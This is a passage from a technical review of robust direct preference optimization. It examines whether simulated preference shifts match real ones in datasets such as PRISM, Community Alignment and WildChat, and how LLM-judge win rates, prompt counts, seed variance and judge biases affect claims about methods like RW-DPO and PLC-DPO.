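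Jian and Yang also fix the drift penalty $\beta$ at 0.1 and the learning rate at $10^{-6}$ for all methods in the four-shift test, so neither is tuned for DPO. This keeps the comparison simple, but the shared values may suit TPO better than DPO, which would help explain TPO's 5-point lead on the unshifted test with the larger LLaMA model. Following Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, researchers could try 20 random settings for each of the seven methods and repeat the whole search three times. That would take 420 training runs per base model, fewer than one pass through TPO's full grid.

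## Do the simulated shifts resemble those met in deployment?

Robust DPO experiments usually simulate shifts with rules that researchers wrote, such as changing the weight on anger or replacing a prompt word with a synonym. Real shifts come from people, and several large datasets now make it possible to measure how much preferences, prompts and labels vary outside a simulation, though these datasets were not built to test robust DPO.

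### Differences between and within countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports the largest survey of this kind. The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and picked one of four responses to each. One was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers chose the other three so that two expressed contrasting values, such as tradition and secular reasoning, and one fell in between.

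People chose the default response 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. These rates vary widely, but most of the disagreement is already present within each country. If the rates applied to every prompt, two random Americans would differ 48% of the time on whether to pick the default, and two random Indians 46% of the time. An American and an Indian would differ 53% of the time, only about 6 points more than two people from the same country.

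A difference like this can also leave the majority preference unchanged. Suppose the three other responses share the remaining choices equally. The default then beats each of them 82% of the time in the United States (61 to 13) and 62% of the time in India (35 to 22). The label-change rate is zero, but the ideal DPO margin falls from 1.5 to 0.5. A model trained on American labels would be overconfident in India, and limiting its margins would reduce its loss there. But it would not raise the model's preference accuracy on individual Indian labels, because always ranking the default first is already the best a single ranking can do.

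The survey also scores each person's values from 0 to 1 on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression. The distributions of scores look similar across the five countries, and each is wide. When they write in English, all 21 language models in the study score near the secular and self-expressive ends, in a region that contains only 41% of people's scores.

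Some of that spread is probably noise. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned these two value scales, or about seven per scale if the split was even. The main analysis leaves out every prompt on which the person chose the default, so an average American's score on each scale is based on about three choices. If everyone picked at random among the three remaining responses, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.24. The rates for the default response do not have this problem, since they are averages over thousands of people.

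People also differ in what they ask. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people had with 21 language models in late 2023. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and estimated how well age, gender, religion, ethnicity and region predict a person's choice of topic. Eleven percent of the estimated effects were significant at the 1% level, about ten times as many as chance would produce. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and people in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

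But these differences are modest. Of the small clusters of similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. The prompts in one cluster, about whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven irreligious people. Kirk and colleagues found that people preferred different responses even to effectively the same prompt, so a change in users changes the labels as well as the prompts.

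Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities on a scale of 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness had average ratings of 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting the participant's own values had an average rating of 54, with a standard deviation of 26. The ArmoRM experiments mostly shift weight among helpfulness, correctness, coherence and honesty, which are close to the qualities that nearly everyone wants. People who agree that helpfulness matters may still disagree about which response is more helpful, but these experiments leave out the kind of preference on which people differ most.

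Rankings of the 21 models also differed between populations. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Part of this variation is probably chance, because random samples of 100 people also gave unstable rankings and the regional samples contain at most a few hundred people.

### Preferences that reverse with the prompt

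Community Alignment, the dataset that followed the five-country survey, contains choices by 3,603 paid annotators. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses the American portion of the dataset to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with the user. The table gives the share of comparisons in which annotators preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

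| Claim in the conversation | Comparisons | Gap in favour of agreeable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, partially valid | 132 | +12.1 points |
| Factual, invalid | 375 | +10.1 |
| About the user's actions or work, invalid | 186 | +7.0 |
| Factual, contested | 684 | −4.4 |
| About the user's actions or work, contested | 666 | −7.8 |
| About the user's view of themselves, contested | 267 | −14.2 |

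The 12 categories in the full set have a weighted average of −1.4 points. Researchers who summarized these annotators with a single weight on agreeableness would set it near zero and miss the effects in both directions.

The gaps in individual rows are uncertain. Every count is a multiple of three, as would happen if each choice among four responses were turned into three pairs. The 267 comparisons in the last row would then come from 89 choices. The standard error of its gap is 4.4 points if the pairs are independent and up to 7.7 if they are not, so the pattern of signs is suggestive but not conclusive.

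An individual's preferences can also reverse from one topic to another. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalization, gives case studies of the same user wanting a detailed answer on one topic and a concise one on another. These were chosen to illustrate the point, so they don't show how often it happens.

Reward-reweighting tests use one mixing weight, alpha, for every prompt. A simulation closer to deployment would let alpha depend on the prompt. Suppose alpha is 0.8 for requests for advice and 0.2 for factual questions. If advice goes from 20% to 60% of prompts, the average alpha rises from 0.32 to 0.56, although nobody's preferences have changed. A method could learn both rules from the training data, which already contains both kinds of prompt. In the Emotion test, by contrast, alpha changes for every prompt and the new rule never appears in training. Some real shifts that look like a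 change in values may therefore call for more data on the rarer prompts rather than a robust objective.

### Prompts over time and across users

Real changes in prompts are much larger than swapping a word for a synonym. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies WildChat, a collection of a million prompts sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 by people who shared them in return for free access. Seegmiller and Preum keep the English prompts and compare sets of 1,000 using MAUVE, a similarity score for collections of text that is close to 1 when two sets are alike and close to 0 when they barely overlap.

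They then measure how much the shift worsens the model's answers. One copy of a base model learns to imitate the WildChat responses to old prompts, and a second copy, the oracle, learns from data from the same source as the test prompts. GPT-4o judges which copy answers better. The table averages the results over three base models and 192 combinations of training and test data.

| What differs between training and test | MAUVE | Loses to the oracle | Beats the oracle |
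|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | | |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

User groups are defined by when people first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day. Measured by MAUVE, these groups are slightly more similar to each other than different time periods are, but the model trained on the wrong group loses twice as often as the one trained on old data.

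The design of the oracle probably explains some of this. For a test on month 7, the time oracle trains on all the data from months 0 to 7. Each "month" is one of 12 equal slices of the data, so only about an eighth of the oracle's examples come from the test month, and half come from the first four months. If the other model trained on those four months, the two models share much of their training data. The oracle for a user group or location trains only on the group being tested, which gives it a much bigger advantage.

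The losses of 87 and 88% may also reflect more than differences in prompts. Seegmiller and Preum observe that heavy users often send the same template with small changes. They keep the oracle's training data separate from the test prompts, but near-copies could still appear in both. The responses came from various OpenAI models, so if the groups used different models, the oracle also learned a different style of answer. The English filter also missed at least one French example from Paris. A simple check would be to have a single model rewrite all the training responses and repeat the comparison.

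Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of representative prompts for each kind of shift and found that later prompts tended to be longer, with more explicit instructions about format. For example, one early user asks for sentences containing a given word, while a later one supplies a detailed template for generating image descriptions. Jian and Yang cite this study as evidence that prompts shift in practice, but their own prompt test replaces at most one word with a synonym, which leaves the task, length and format the same.

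The study trains its models by imitation, without preference pairs, so its loss rates may not carry over to DPO. Its data also end in May 2024, and people may use current models quite differently.

### How much disagreement is error?

Label flips represent annotators who make mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines why annotators disagreed in two preference datasets, starting from 100 sampled disagreements in each. Annotators wanted different lengths and formats, had different backgrounds and goals, or had different tastes. They also disagreed about whether a model should refuse a request, and about which of two refusals was better. Correcting labeling errors would not settle these disagreements, because both annotators may have recorded what they wanted.

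*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, attributes the disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation from random variation. A model can learn the systematic variation. Injected label flips fairly simulate only the random variation.

The two parts can be separated if some annotators judge the same pair twice. Suppose each judgement has an independent chance of being a mistake. Let $A_{\text{same}}$ be how often a person gives the same answer twice, and $A_{\text{two}}$ how often two different people agree. Without mistakes, two people would agree at the rate

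$$A_{\text{true}} = \frac12 + \frac{A_{\text{two}}-\frac12}{2A_{\text{same}}-1}.$$

As a hypothetical example, if people repeat their own answer 82% of the time, the error rate is 10%. If two people agree 60% of the time, they would agree 66% of the time without errors. So about 6 of the 40 points of disagreement come from mistakes and 34 from differences in taste. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, which is enough to estimate agreement between people, but the formula also needs repeated judgements from the same person.

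The formula also assumes that people's preferences stay the same between the two judgements. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) had one annotator rate a set of images again after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.54 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people, and the changed ratings did not seem to come from ambiguous images. One person's ratings of images are weak evidence about preferences between texts, but they show how a change in standards can look like noise.

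Kim and colleagues cite change over time as one reason to protect against label uncertainty, but they simulate it by flipping every label with the same probability. When that probability is below 50%, every majority preference stays the same. By contrast, an annotator with stricter standards or a new group of users can reverse some preferences and leave the rest unchanged.

### Responses the training data never contained

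A dataset can miss real differences between people if its responses are too similar. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the reference model writes only secular replies, the two groups may label them identically, which makes the label-change rate between the groups close to zero. When a newer model offers spiritual replies, the groups disagree, and the old labels contain no information about which reply each group would choose.

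*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* finds that a model's four independent responses to an everyday prompt include at least one traditional response 15% of the time, and at least one that emphasizes economic or physical security 30% of the time. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values in a single request raises these figures to 60% and 53%.

They then train models on PRISM prompts, using a GPT-4o judge that always prefers a given value, such as tradition. When DPO and the other fine-tuning methods use independently sampled responses, the resulting models beat the original about half the time, no better than chance. With the diverse responses, they win roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. The same judge labels the training pairs and scores the results, so these figures may overstate how well the models learned the value as people understand it. But both sets of responses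 had the same judge, so it does not explain the difference in win rates.

This matters for any method or test that holds the response pairs fixed, as Jian and Yang do in their ambiguity set. If disagreements don't show up in those pairs, a shift simulated with them will be milder than the one in deployment, and every method will look more robust than it is.

### What each construction keeps and loses

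The table compares the four constructions with the features of real shifts described above.

| Feature of real shifts | Reweighted rewards | Held-out or reweighted groups | Injected label flips | Changed prompts or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Chosen by the researchers | Real, if the groups are real people | None if uniform, chosen if pair-dependent | Chosen by the researchers, or set by the second dataset |
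| Size | Adjustable, but rarely reported as a label-change rate | Real for a held-out group, arbitrary for new proportions | Adjustable, but real error rates are seldom known | Tiny for synonyms, possibly total for a new dataset |
| Dependence on the prompt | Lost, since one alpha covers every prompt | Kept | Lost if uniform, partly kept if pair-dependent | Kept only if people label the new prompts |
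| Several factors moving together | Lost | Kept if each group brings its own prompts | Lost | Lost for synonyms, kept but hard to separate for a new dataset |
| Change over time | Lost | Lost, unless the groups are time periods | Lost | Lost, unless the split follows dates |
| Responses from newer models | Partly kept, since the reward can score any text | Usually lost | Lost | Lost for synonyms, often kept for a new dataset |

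Tests with real groups preserve the most features of deployment shifts, but robust DPO papers use them less often than shifts generated by formulas. Ramesh and colleagues' five-country experiment uses real opinions, but its responses are fixed survey options, so it can't test new responses. Jian and Yang's six groups are clusters of similar texts, all labeled by the same reward model, so their group test also doesn't capture the direction in which real preferences shift.

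Separate tests can understate a shift in which several factors move together. Consider a model with the following preference accuracies:

| | Everyday prompts | Value-laden prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old users | 90% | 80% |
| New users | 88% | 60% |

If 10% of the old users' prompts are value-laden, the model's accuracy is 89%. It falls to 85% if half of their prompts are value-laden, and to about 85% if new users arrive but send the old mix of prompts. If new users arrive and half of their prompts are value-laden, it falls to 74%. This combined loss of 15 points is almost twice the sum of the two separate losses, because the model is worst on the prompts that the new users send more often.

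Jian and Yang include a combined test, but it applies a synonym, a new alpha and new cluster proportions independently of each other. That may be one reason DPO on LLaMA-3.2-1B scores slightly higher on the combined test than on the preference test alone. To make the shifts interact, they could give each cluster its own alpha and increase the share of the clusters whose alpha is furthest from the training average.

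### Do gains on synthetic shifts predict gains on natural ones?

Researchers have studied this question longest in image classification. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models on synthetic shifts, such as added noise and simulated weather, and on natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs. They found that robustness to the synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to the natural ones. Most of the robust training techniques they examined gave no robustness to the natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data.

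There is much less evidence for preference data. Sahu and Wells come closest to such a test, because they run the same methods under a simulated change in alpha and on human labels from HH-RLHF. The methods rank in broadly the same order on both, but without in-distribution scores, this may only mean that some methods are better everywhere. Jian and Yang's results point the other way. Dr. DPO is the worst of four methods under their simulated preference shift but the best on the exam leaderboard, although an exam is not a preference shift.

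A proper test would compute each method's robustness gain under a simulated shift and under a natural one, and correlate the two. It would need many more models than these papers train. With seven methods, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, while with 30 models 0.36 is enough. Researchers could reach 30 models by including several radii and training lengths for each method. The natural shift could be a held-out country in Community Alignment, or later WildChat prompts with newly collected labels.

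An oracle like the one in the WildChat study, here DPO trained on the new population's own labels, would make the result on the natural shift easier to interpret. If ordinary DPO scores 70% on that population, a robust method 73%, and the oracle 80%, the robust method has closed 30% of the gap between DPO and the oracle. The same 3-point gain would be much more impressive if the gap were 4 points than if it were 20.

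Controlled shifts still have an advantage over natural ones because researchers who change only alpha or flip only labels know what caused the drop in performance. They can then check whether a method works for the reason its theory gives. The WildChat losses, by contrast, could come from new prompts, repeated templates or a different model's responses, and the data alone are not enough to tell which.

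Supporters of simulated tests can also argue that a method that fails under a simple shift is unlikely to work under a messy one. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the test separates good methods from bad. Suppose 20% of robust methods would help in deployment, and a simulated test passes 80% of those and 60% of the rest, a high rate because researchers often design the test to match the method. A method that passes then has a 25% chance of helping, and one that fails has an 11% chance. Failing is the stronger evidence, but neither result changes the odds by much. If the test passed only 20% of the unhelpful methods, a pass would raise the chance to 50% and a failure would lower it to 6%.

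The argument is weaker still when the simulated shift is a different kind from the real one. Suppose the main change in deployment is that a minority with consistent preferences makes up more of the users. KLDPO's extra weight on high-loss pairs could then help, but a developer who had screened methods with label flips would probably have rejected KLDPO.

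## Can win rates from an LLM judge detect a robustness gain?

Researchers usually want to know how good a model's own responses are under a preference shift, simulated or natural. Preference accuracy tests a model only on responses already in a dataset, and human ratings are slow and expensive, so many papers on robust DPO report win rates from an automatic judge. Those win rates can mislead if the judge's preferences differ from those of the people in the shifted test, or if there are too few prompts or training runs to separate a gain from chance.

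### One judge has one set of preferences

Suppose a judge scores responses as in the Emotion test, with a weight $\alpha_J$ on anger and the rest on fear. Take the two illustrative models from the discussion of that test. DPO's responses average 0.70 for fear and 0.10 for anger, and the robust model's average 0.55 and 0.30. Under this judge, the robust model's average lead is $0.35\,\alpha_J - 0.15$. If the mixed scores of single responses are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two responses has a standard deviation of about 0.42, and the robust model's win rate is

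$$\text{win rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.35\,\alpha_J-0.15}{0.42}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Judge's weight on anger | Robust model's win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (same as the training labels) | 39% |
| 0.3 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.9 (same as the shifted users) | 65% |

The robust model wins 39% of comparisons among the old users and 65% among the new ones, a robustness gain of 26 points. A researcher whose judge puts a weight of 0.3 on anger would report that the robust model loses. If the researcher used that judge and the same prompts for both the in-distribution and the shifted test, the robust model would win 46% of comparisons in each, a robustness gain of zero.

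A fixed judge is enough when the target preferences stay the same, as in a label-flip test, where the model should always learn the clean preferences. Even then, the judge may not agree with the clean labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as its main judge. This judge disagrees with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs with no added flips. Some of those labels are probably wrong, and in other cases the judge is wrong or reflects different preferences.

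When researchers simulate the shift with a formula, they can use the new formula as the judge, so the judge matches the new preferences by construction. Real groups of people have no such formula, so researchers need some way to imitate them.

### Can a judge stand in for other people?

One approach is to describe a person in the judge's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that judges given no description tend to agree with White, college-educated annotators. Adding a demographic profile has little effect on instruction-tuned judges on average across groups, but that average can hide gains for some groups and losses for others.

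A weak persona can hide most of a robustness gain. Suppose groups A and B disagree on a fifth of the prompts, and a robust model writes the response B prefers on all of them. If the models are otherwise equally good, the robust model wins 40% of comparisons among members of A and 60% among members of B. Suppose a judge told to answer as a member of B still sides with A on three-quarters of the contested prompts. The robust model then wins 45% of the judge's comparisons, so its win rate appears to rise by 5 points from A to B instead of 20.

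Other methods fit the judge to people's recorded decisions. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) uses demonstration data from each evaluator to simulate that person's judgments. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) covers a related technique that trains a few numerical vectors that accompany the judge's instructions. Both need data from the people they imitate. If researchers already have preference labels from the shifted population, they can compute preference accuracy directly, so the main benefit of a fitted judge is that it can also score new responses. They should set some labels aside to validate the judge. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), systems that use LLM judges rarely separate the data for adjusting a judge from the data for validating it.

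A rubric, a written list of what to reward, is easier to control. Prometheus, an open model, grades responses against a rubric and a reference answer that the user supplies, and its developers report results comparable to GPT-4's when it has both. A rubric that rewards brevity can show whether a method produces shorter answers, but researchers would still have to find out how much a given group of people values brevity.

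Researchers can also switch to another reward model, but the two may share training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model from INF Tech whose training pairs come from the 80,000 that Skywork used for an earlier reward model. Agreement between these two models would be weak evidence that a result holds for people in general.

Changing the judge can also change the ranking of methods. Liu and colleagues use two safety classifiers to label responses from Pythia-2.8B. Before any fine-tuning, MD-Judge labels 73.3% of the responses unsafe, while Nemotron Safety Guard labels 26.9% unsafe. After training on clean labels, cDPO's unsafe rate is about 3 percentage points higher than DPO's under MD-Judge but lower under Nemotron (16.9% against 19.2%). Both classifiers rate CompassDPO's responses the safest by a wide margin. In this comparison,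 only the large difference between methods holds under both judges.

### How many prompts does a win rate need?

A win rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 1,000 prompts and a win rate near 50%, that is 1.6 points, so the 95% margin is about 3 points either way. If a method's true win rate is 52%, a test with 1,000 prompts will find a significant difference from 50% only about a quarter of the time. The number of prompts needed to detect a lead of $\delta$ with 80% probability is

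$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2},$$

where 1.96 sets the 5% significance level and 0.84 the 80% probability of detection. For a 2-point lead, $n$ is about 4,900.

This assumes that the judge always chooses as the target population would. Suppose it agrees with the target preference with probability $a$, and its errors have nothing to do with which method wrote the response. The win rate it reports is then

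$$p' = a\,p + (1-a)(1-p),$$

the same formula as for randomly flipped labels. A judge with 75% agreement turns a true 52% into 51%. Halving the lead quadruples the number of prompts, and in general the number grows by a factor of $1/(2a-1)^2$.

| Judge's agreement with the target preference | Prompts needed to detect 52% against 50% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4,900 |
| 90% | 7,700 |
| 77% | 16,700 |
| 75% | 19,600 |
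| 72% | 25,300 |

The lower rows are realistic. The Skywork judge agrees with about 77% of UltraFeedback's labels. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a study with 288 participants on one topic, an LLM judge of argument quality agrees with the majority of human raters 72.0% of the time. But 84% of the time, it matches the rest of the group at least as well as an individual rater does, so a low agreement rate partly reflects how much people disagree.

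A robustness gain is harder to measure than one model's lead over another because it compares two win rates, each with its own error. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9,800 prompts per test, or 39,200 with a judge that agrees 75% of the time. Researchers can reduce this by judging the same pairs of responses under both sets of preferences. Only prompts where the verdict changes then add noise, so about 3,900 prompts are enough if the verdict changes on 20% of them.

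Common benchmarks are much smaller. The table gives the smallest lead over 50% that would be detected with 80% probability at each of the sizes Cho and colleagues use.

| Test set | Prompts | 95% margin | Smallest detectable lead, perfect judge | With 75% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 80 | 11.0 points | 15.7 points | 31 points |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,000 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 6.3 |

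Cho and colleagues' main label-flip table uses the 80 Vicuna prompts. At flip rates of 5, 10, 20 and 30%, their method, PLC-DPO, has win rates of 66.9%, 65.6%, 71.3% and 61.9% against DPO trained on clean labels. With so few prompts, these figures support a lead over DPO but give almost no evidence of how that lead changes with the flip rate. PLC-DPO's 6-point lead over ROPO, the next-best method, at 20% flips could also easily be due to chance.

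### Variation between training runs

Adding prompts does not reduce the differences between training runs. Cho and colleagues trained DPO with three random seeds and compared each model with a fixed DPO model trained with one of those seeds. On the 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, their win rates averaged 46.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. If the run that shares the reference model's seed scored 50%, the other two averaged about 45%. Two runs of the same method on the same data can therefore differ by more than the improvements many papers claim.

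If a method's win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of $s$ points, detecting a 2-point lead over a fixed reference takes at least $7.85\,s^2/4$ runs, no matter how many prompts are used. That means at least 3 runs if the standard deviation is 1.1 points and 17 if it is 2.9. Both standard deviations occur in a single experiment on a newer method, RW-DPO.

### The RW-DPO result

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compares its method, RW-DPO, with PLC-DPO, using PLC-DPO's training recipe and judge. Both methods use the model's margins to find labels that may be wrong, but they treat those labels differently.

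PLC-DPO subtracts a running average from each margin and divides by a running standard deviation to get a standardized margin $z$. It then weights three possible states of the label in proportion to a fixed starting weight times $e^{z/\tau}$ for correct, $e^{-z/\tau}$ for flipped and $e^{-|z|/\tau'}$ for a tie. The loss combines ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that pulls the margin towards zero. Because the method subtracts the average, it can treat a label as flipped even when the model agrees with it. Suppose the average margin is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a pair has a margin of 0.5, which is positive and so agrees with the label. Then $z=-1$, and with Cho and colleagues' default settings ($\tau=0.55$, $\tau'=1.15$) and equal starting weights, the flipped state gets 91% of the weight.

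RW-DPO starts from the same loss as FA-DPO but estimates a reliability weight $w$ (one minus the flip probability) directly for each pair, instead of predicting it from features such as length. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the pair uninformative, and 0 reverses the label. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. Luo and colleagues measure the contradiction without subtracting the average, so a negative value always means that the model disagrees with the label. With the settings they chose for the language model, the weights settle no lower than about 0.54, so the method reduces the influence of suspicious pairs but never reverses their labels.

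They fine-tune Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs, with three seeds at each flip rate. They use the Skywork reward model to compare responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on clean labels for the same time. The table also gives preference accuracy on clean held-out pairs.

| Training labels flipped | RW-DPO win rate | DPO win rate | RW-DPO accuracy | DPO accuracy |
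|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.8 ± 0.2% | 50.0 ± 1.1% | 65.1% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 53.4 ± 1.2% | 45.9 ± 1.0% | 64.3% | 65.5% |
| 20% | 53.7 ± 1.1% | 41.7 ± 1.8% | 63.4% | 64.8% |
| 30% | 55.1 ± 2.9% | 34.5 ± 0.2% | 61.2% | 65.3% |

RW-DPO is far more robust than DPO when measured by win rate, with a lead that grows from 2.8 to 20.6 points as the flip rate rises. However, its preference accuracy is slightly lower than DPO's at every flip rate, and the gap grows from 1.6 to 4.1 points.

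The test is large enough to show that RW-DPO beats DPO at high flip rates, but not that RW-DPO improves as more labels are wrong. Its win rate rises by 1.7 points, from 53.4% to 55.1%, and the standard error of that rise is about 1.8 points from the seeds alone. RW-DPO's lead over clean-label DPO is 3 to 5 points, about twice its standard error at each flip rate, so it is probably real for this judge.

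The two measures also give conflicting results for the other methods. At a flip rate of 30%, the ranking of the five methods by win rate is nearly the reverse of their ranking by accuracy.

| Method | Win rate, 30% flips | Preference accuracy, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 29.9% | 66.9% |
| DPO | 34.5% | 65.3% |
| rDPO | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| RW-DPO | 55.1% | 61.2% |

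Luo and colleagues conclude that accuracy "does not track generation quality here", because the methods with the highest accuracy have the lowest win rates. This conclusion depends on win rate tracking quality, which is the point in question. A model could plausibly write better responses while getting worse at ranking other models' responses, but showing this requires evidence that doesn't come from the judge.

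### What might the judge be rewarding?

Correcting wrong labels probably does not explain the whole result. At a flip rate of 30%, RW-DPO reduces the weight of only 30% of the flipped pairs and 13% of the clean ones, so about 26% of the pairs that keep their full weight still have the wrong label. DPO's win rate is 41.7% with 20% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30%, so training DPO on only the full-weight pairs might give a win rate of around 38%, not the observed 55%. This estimate may be too low, because the pairs that the model contradicts most strongly also have the largest effect on training.

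PLC-DPO is a further reason for doubt. Luo and colleagues applied its formula to the final models and found that its corrections fall on flipped pairs no more often than chance, yet its win rates match RW-DPO's. Cho and colleagues' own measurements of how well the formula identifies flips are mixed. At a flip rate of 20%, they report an AUROC of 0.73 in one experiment and 0.49 in another that corrupts hard pairs. (AUROC is the probability that a flipped pair gets a higher flip score than an unflipped one, so 0.5 is chance.)

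Another explanation is that the methods differ in how far they move the model in the time available. DPO trained for one epoch on clean labels wins only 37.8% of comparisons with DPO trained for two, so the baseline was still improving quickly. Flipped labels partly cancel correct ones and slow the model's movement. cDPO shrinks the margins and has the lowest win rate, while rDPO enlarges them and beats DPO. RW-DPO gives less weight to pairs that pull against the direction the model is already moving, so it may move further in two epochs. The baseline also had only 621 updates, compared with the roughly 1,000 implied by Cho and colleagues' larger dataset. Training DPO for four or six epochs would show whether it catches up. Comparing models at the same KL divergence from the reference model would also help.

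The win rate may also rise because the judge disagrees with some of the labels. On clean pairs, PLC-DPO assigns more weight to the flipped state when the Skywork model disagrees with the label, with an AUROC of 0.78. Reversing such labels would move the model towards the judge's preferences and away from the dataset's, which would raise the win rate and lower the accuracy. The higher win rate would reflect a real improvement if the judge is right about those pairs, and otherwise only a closer match to the judge's preferences.

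Response length is the simplest explanation to check, but Luo and colleagues do not report lengths with their win rates, so it is unknown whether RW-DPO's responses are longer. Suppose two models write equally good responses, and the judge picks the longer one 60% of the time. A model whose response is longer on 75% of prompts would then have a win rate of $0.75\times0.6+0.25\times0.4=55\%$, almost exactly RW-DPO's figure at 30% flips.

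### Length, position and self-preference

Reward models often give long responses high scores whether or not they are helpful, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which also studies preferences for more paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words that overlap with the prompt. The Skywork judge is one of the best available reward models and led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested it for bias, but it is weaker when style and quality conflict. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 97.0% accuracy on the easy part and 86.5% on the hard part, where the better response has the less attractive style and the judge's error rate is over four times as high.

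Preferring longer responses is not always a bias, since people often want more detail. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects real human choices in which the person preferred the shorter response, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length will fail on these pairs. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five LLM judges chose formatted text more often than people did, while GPT-4o chose it about as often. People chose it 57% of the time, but that figure comes from two annotators and 30 pairs, so it could be off by 13 points.

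A length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if the two models' responses had the same length. Cho and colleagues planned to report it where available, but their tables contain only ordinary win rates. It is also unclear which method they ran as the rDPO baseline. They credit rDPO to Chowdhury and colleagues in one place, but in the list of baselines they credit it to a paper on separating length from quality in DPO, which proposes a different method with a similar name.

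Position bias affects judges that see both responses at once. Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first on 20% of prompts, regardless of content. A method with a true win rate of 60% would then score 68% if its response always came first. Randomizing the order removes this advantage, but the method would score 58% instead of 60%, so the test would need about 1.6 times as many prompts as with an unbiased judge. A reward model scores each response alone, so it has no position bias.

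LLM judges also tend to favour their own responses, as Arawjo notes. The earlier problem of using one reward model as both annotator and judge can persist in a milder form when the two are only related, as when GPT-4o-mini judges models trained on GPT-4's ratings.

Cho and colleagues checked their results with a judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which compared the same Qwen2.5-7B responses, in random order, on the 80 Vicuna prompts. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO fell from 76.9% with the Skywork judge to 61.3% with Claude, and ROPO's fell from 71.9% to 55.0%. Since the responses were identical, the difference comes from the judges. PLC-DPO still ranks first, but its lead over DPO shrinks by more than half. On 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts judged by Claude, PLC-DPO's win rate is 56.75% and ROPO's is 56.50%, a difference of half a win.

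### Correcting for judge errors

Agreement rates do not show whether a judge's errors favour one method. Let $t$ be the probability that the judge awards a win when the target population would, and $f$ the probability that it awards one when the population would not. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the relation between a true rate and the rate that an imperfect judge reports, which for win rates becomes

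$$p' = f + (t-f)\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{p'-f}{t-f}.$$

With $t=0.75$ and $f=0.25$, a true win rate of 50% gives a reported win rate of 50%. With $t=0.80$ and $f=0.30$, the judge still agrees with people 75% of the time, but the same true win rate gives a reported 55%. Adding prompts makes a false lead more likely to look significant, because it reduces the random error but not the bias. With 19,600 prompts, a judge bias of 1 point would give one of two equally good models a statistically significant lead 80% of the time.

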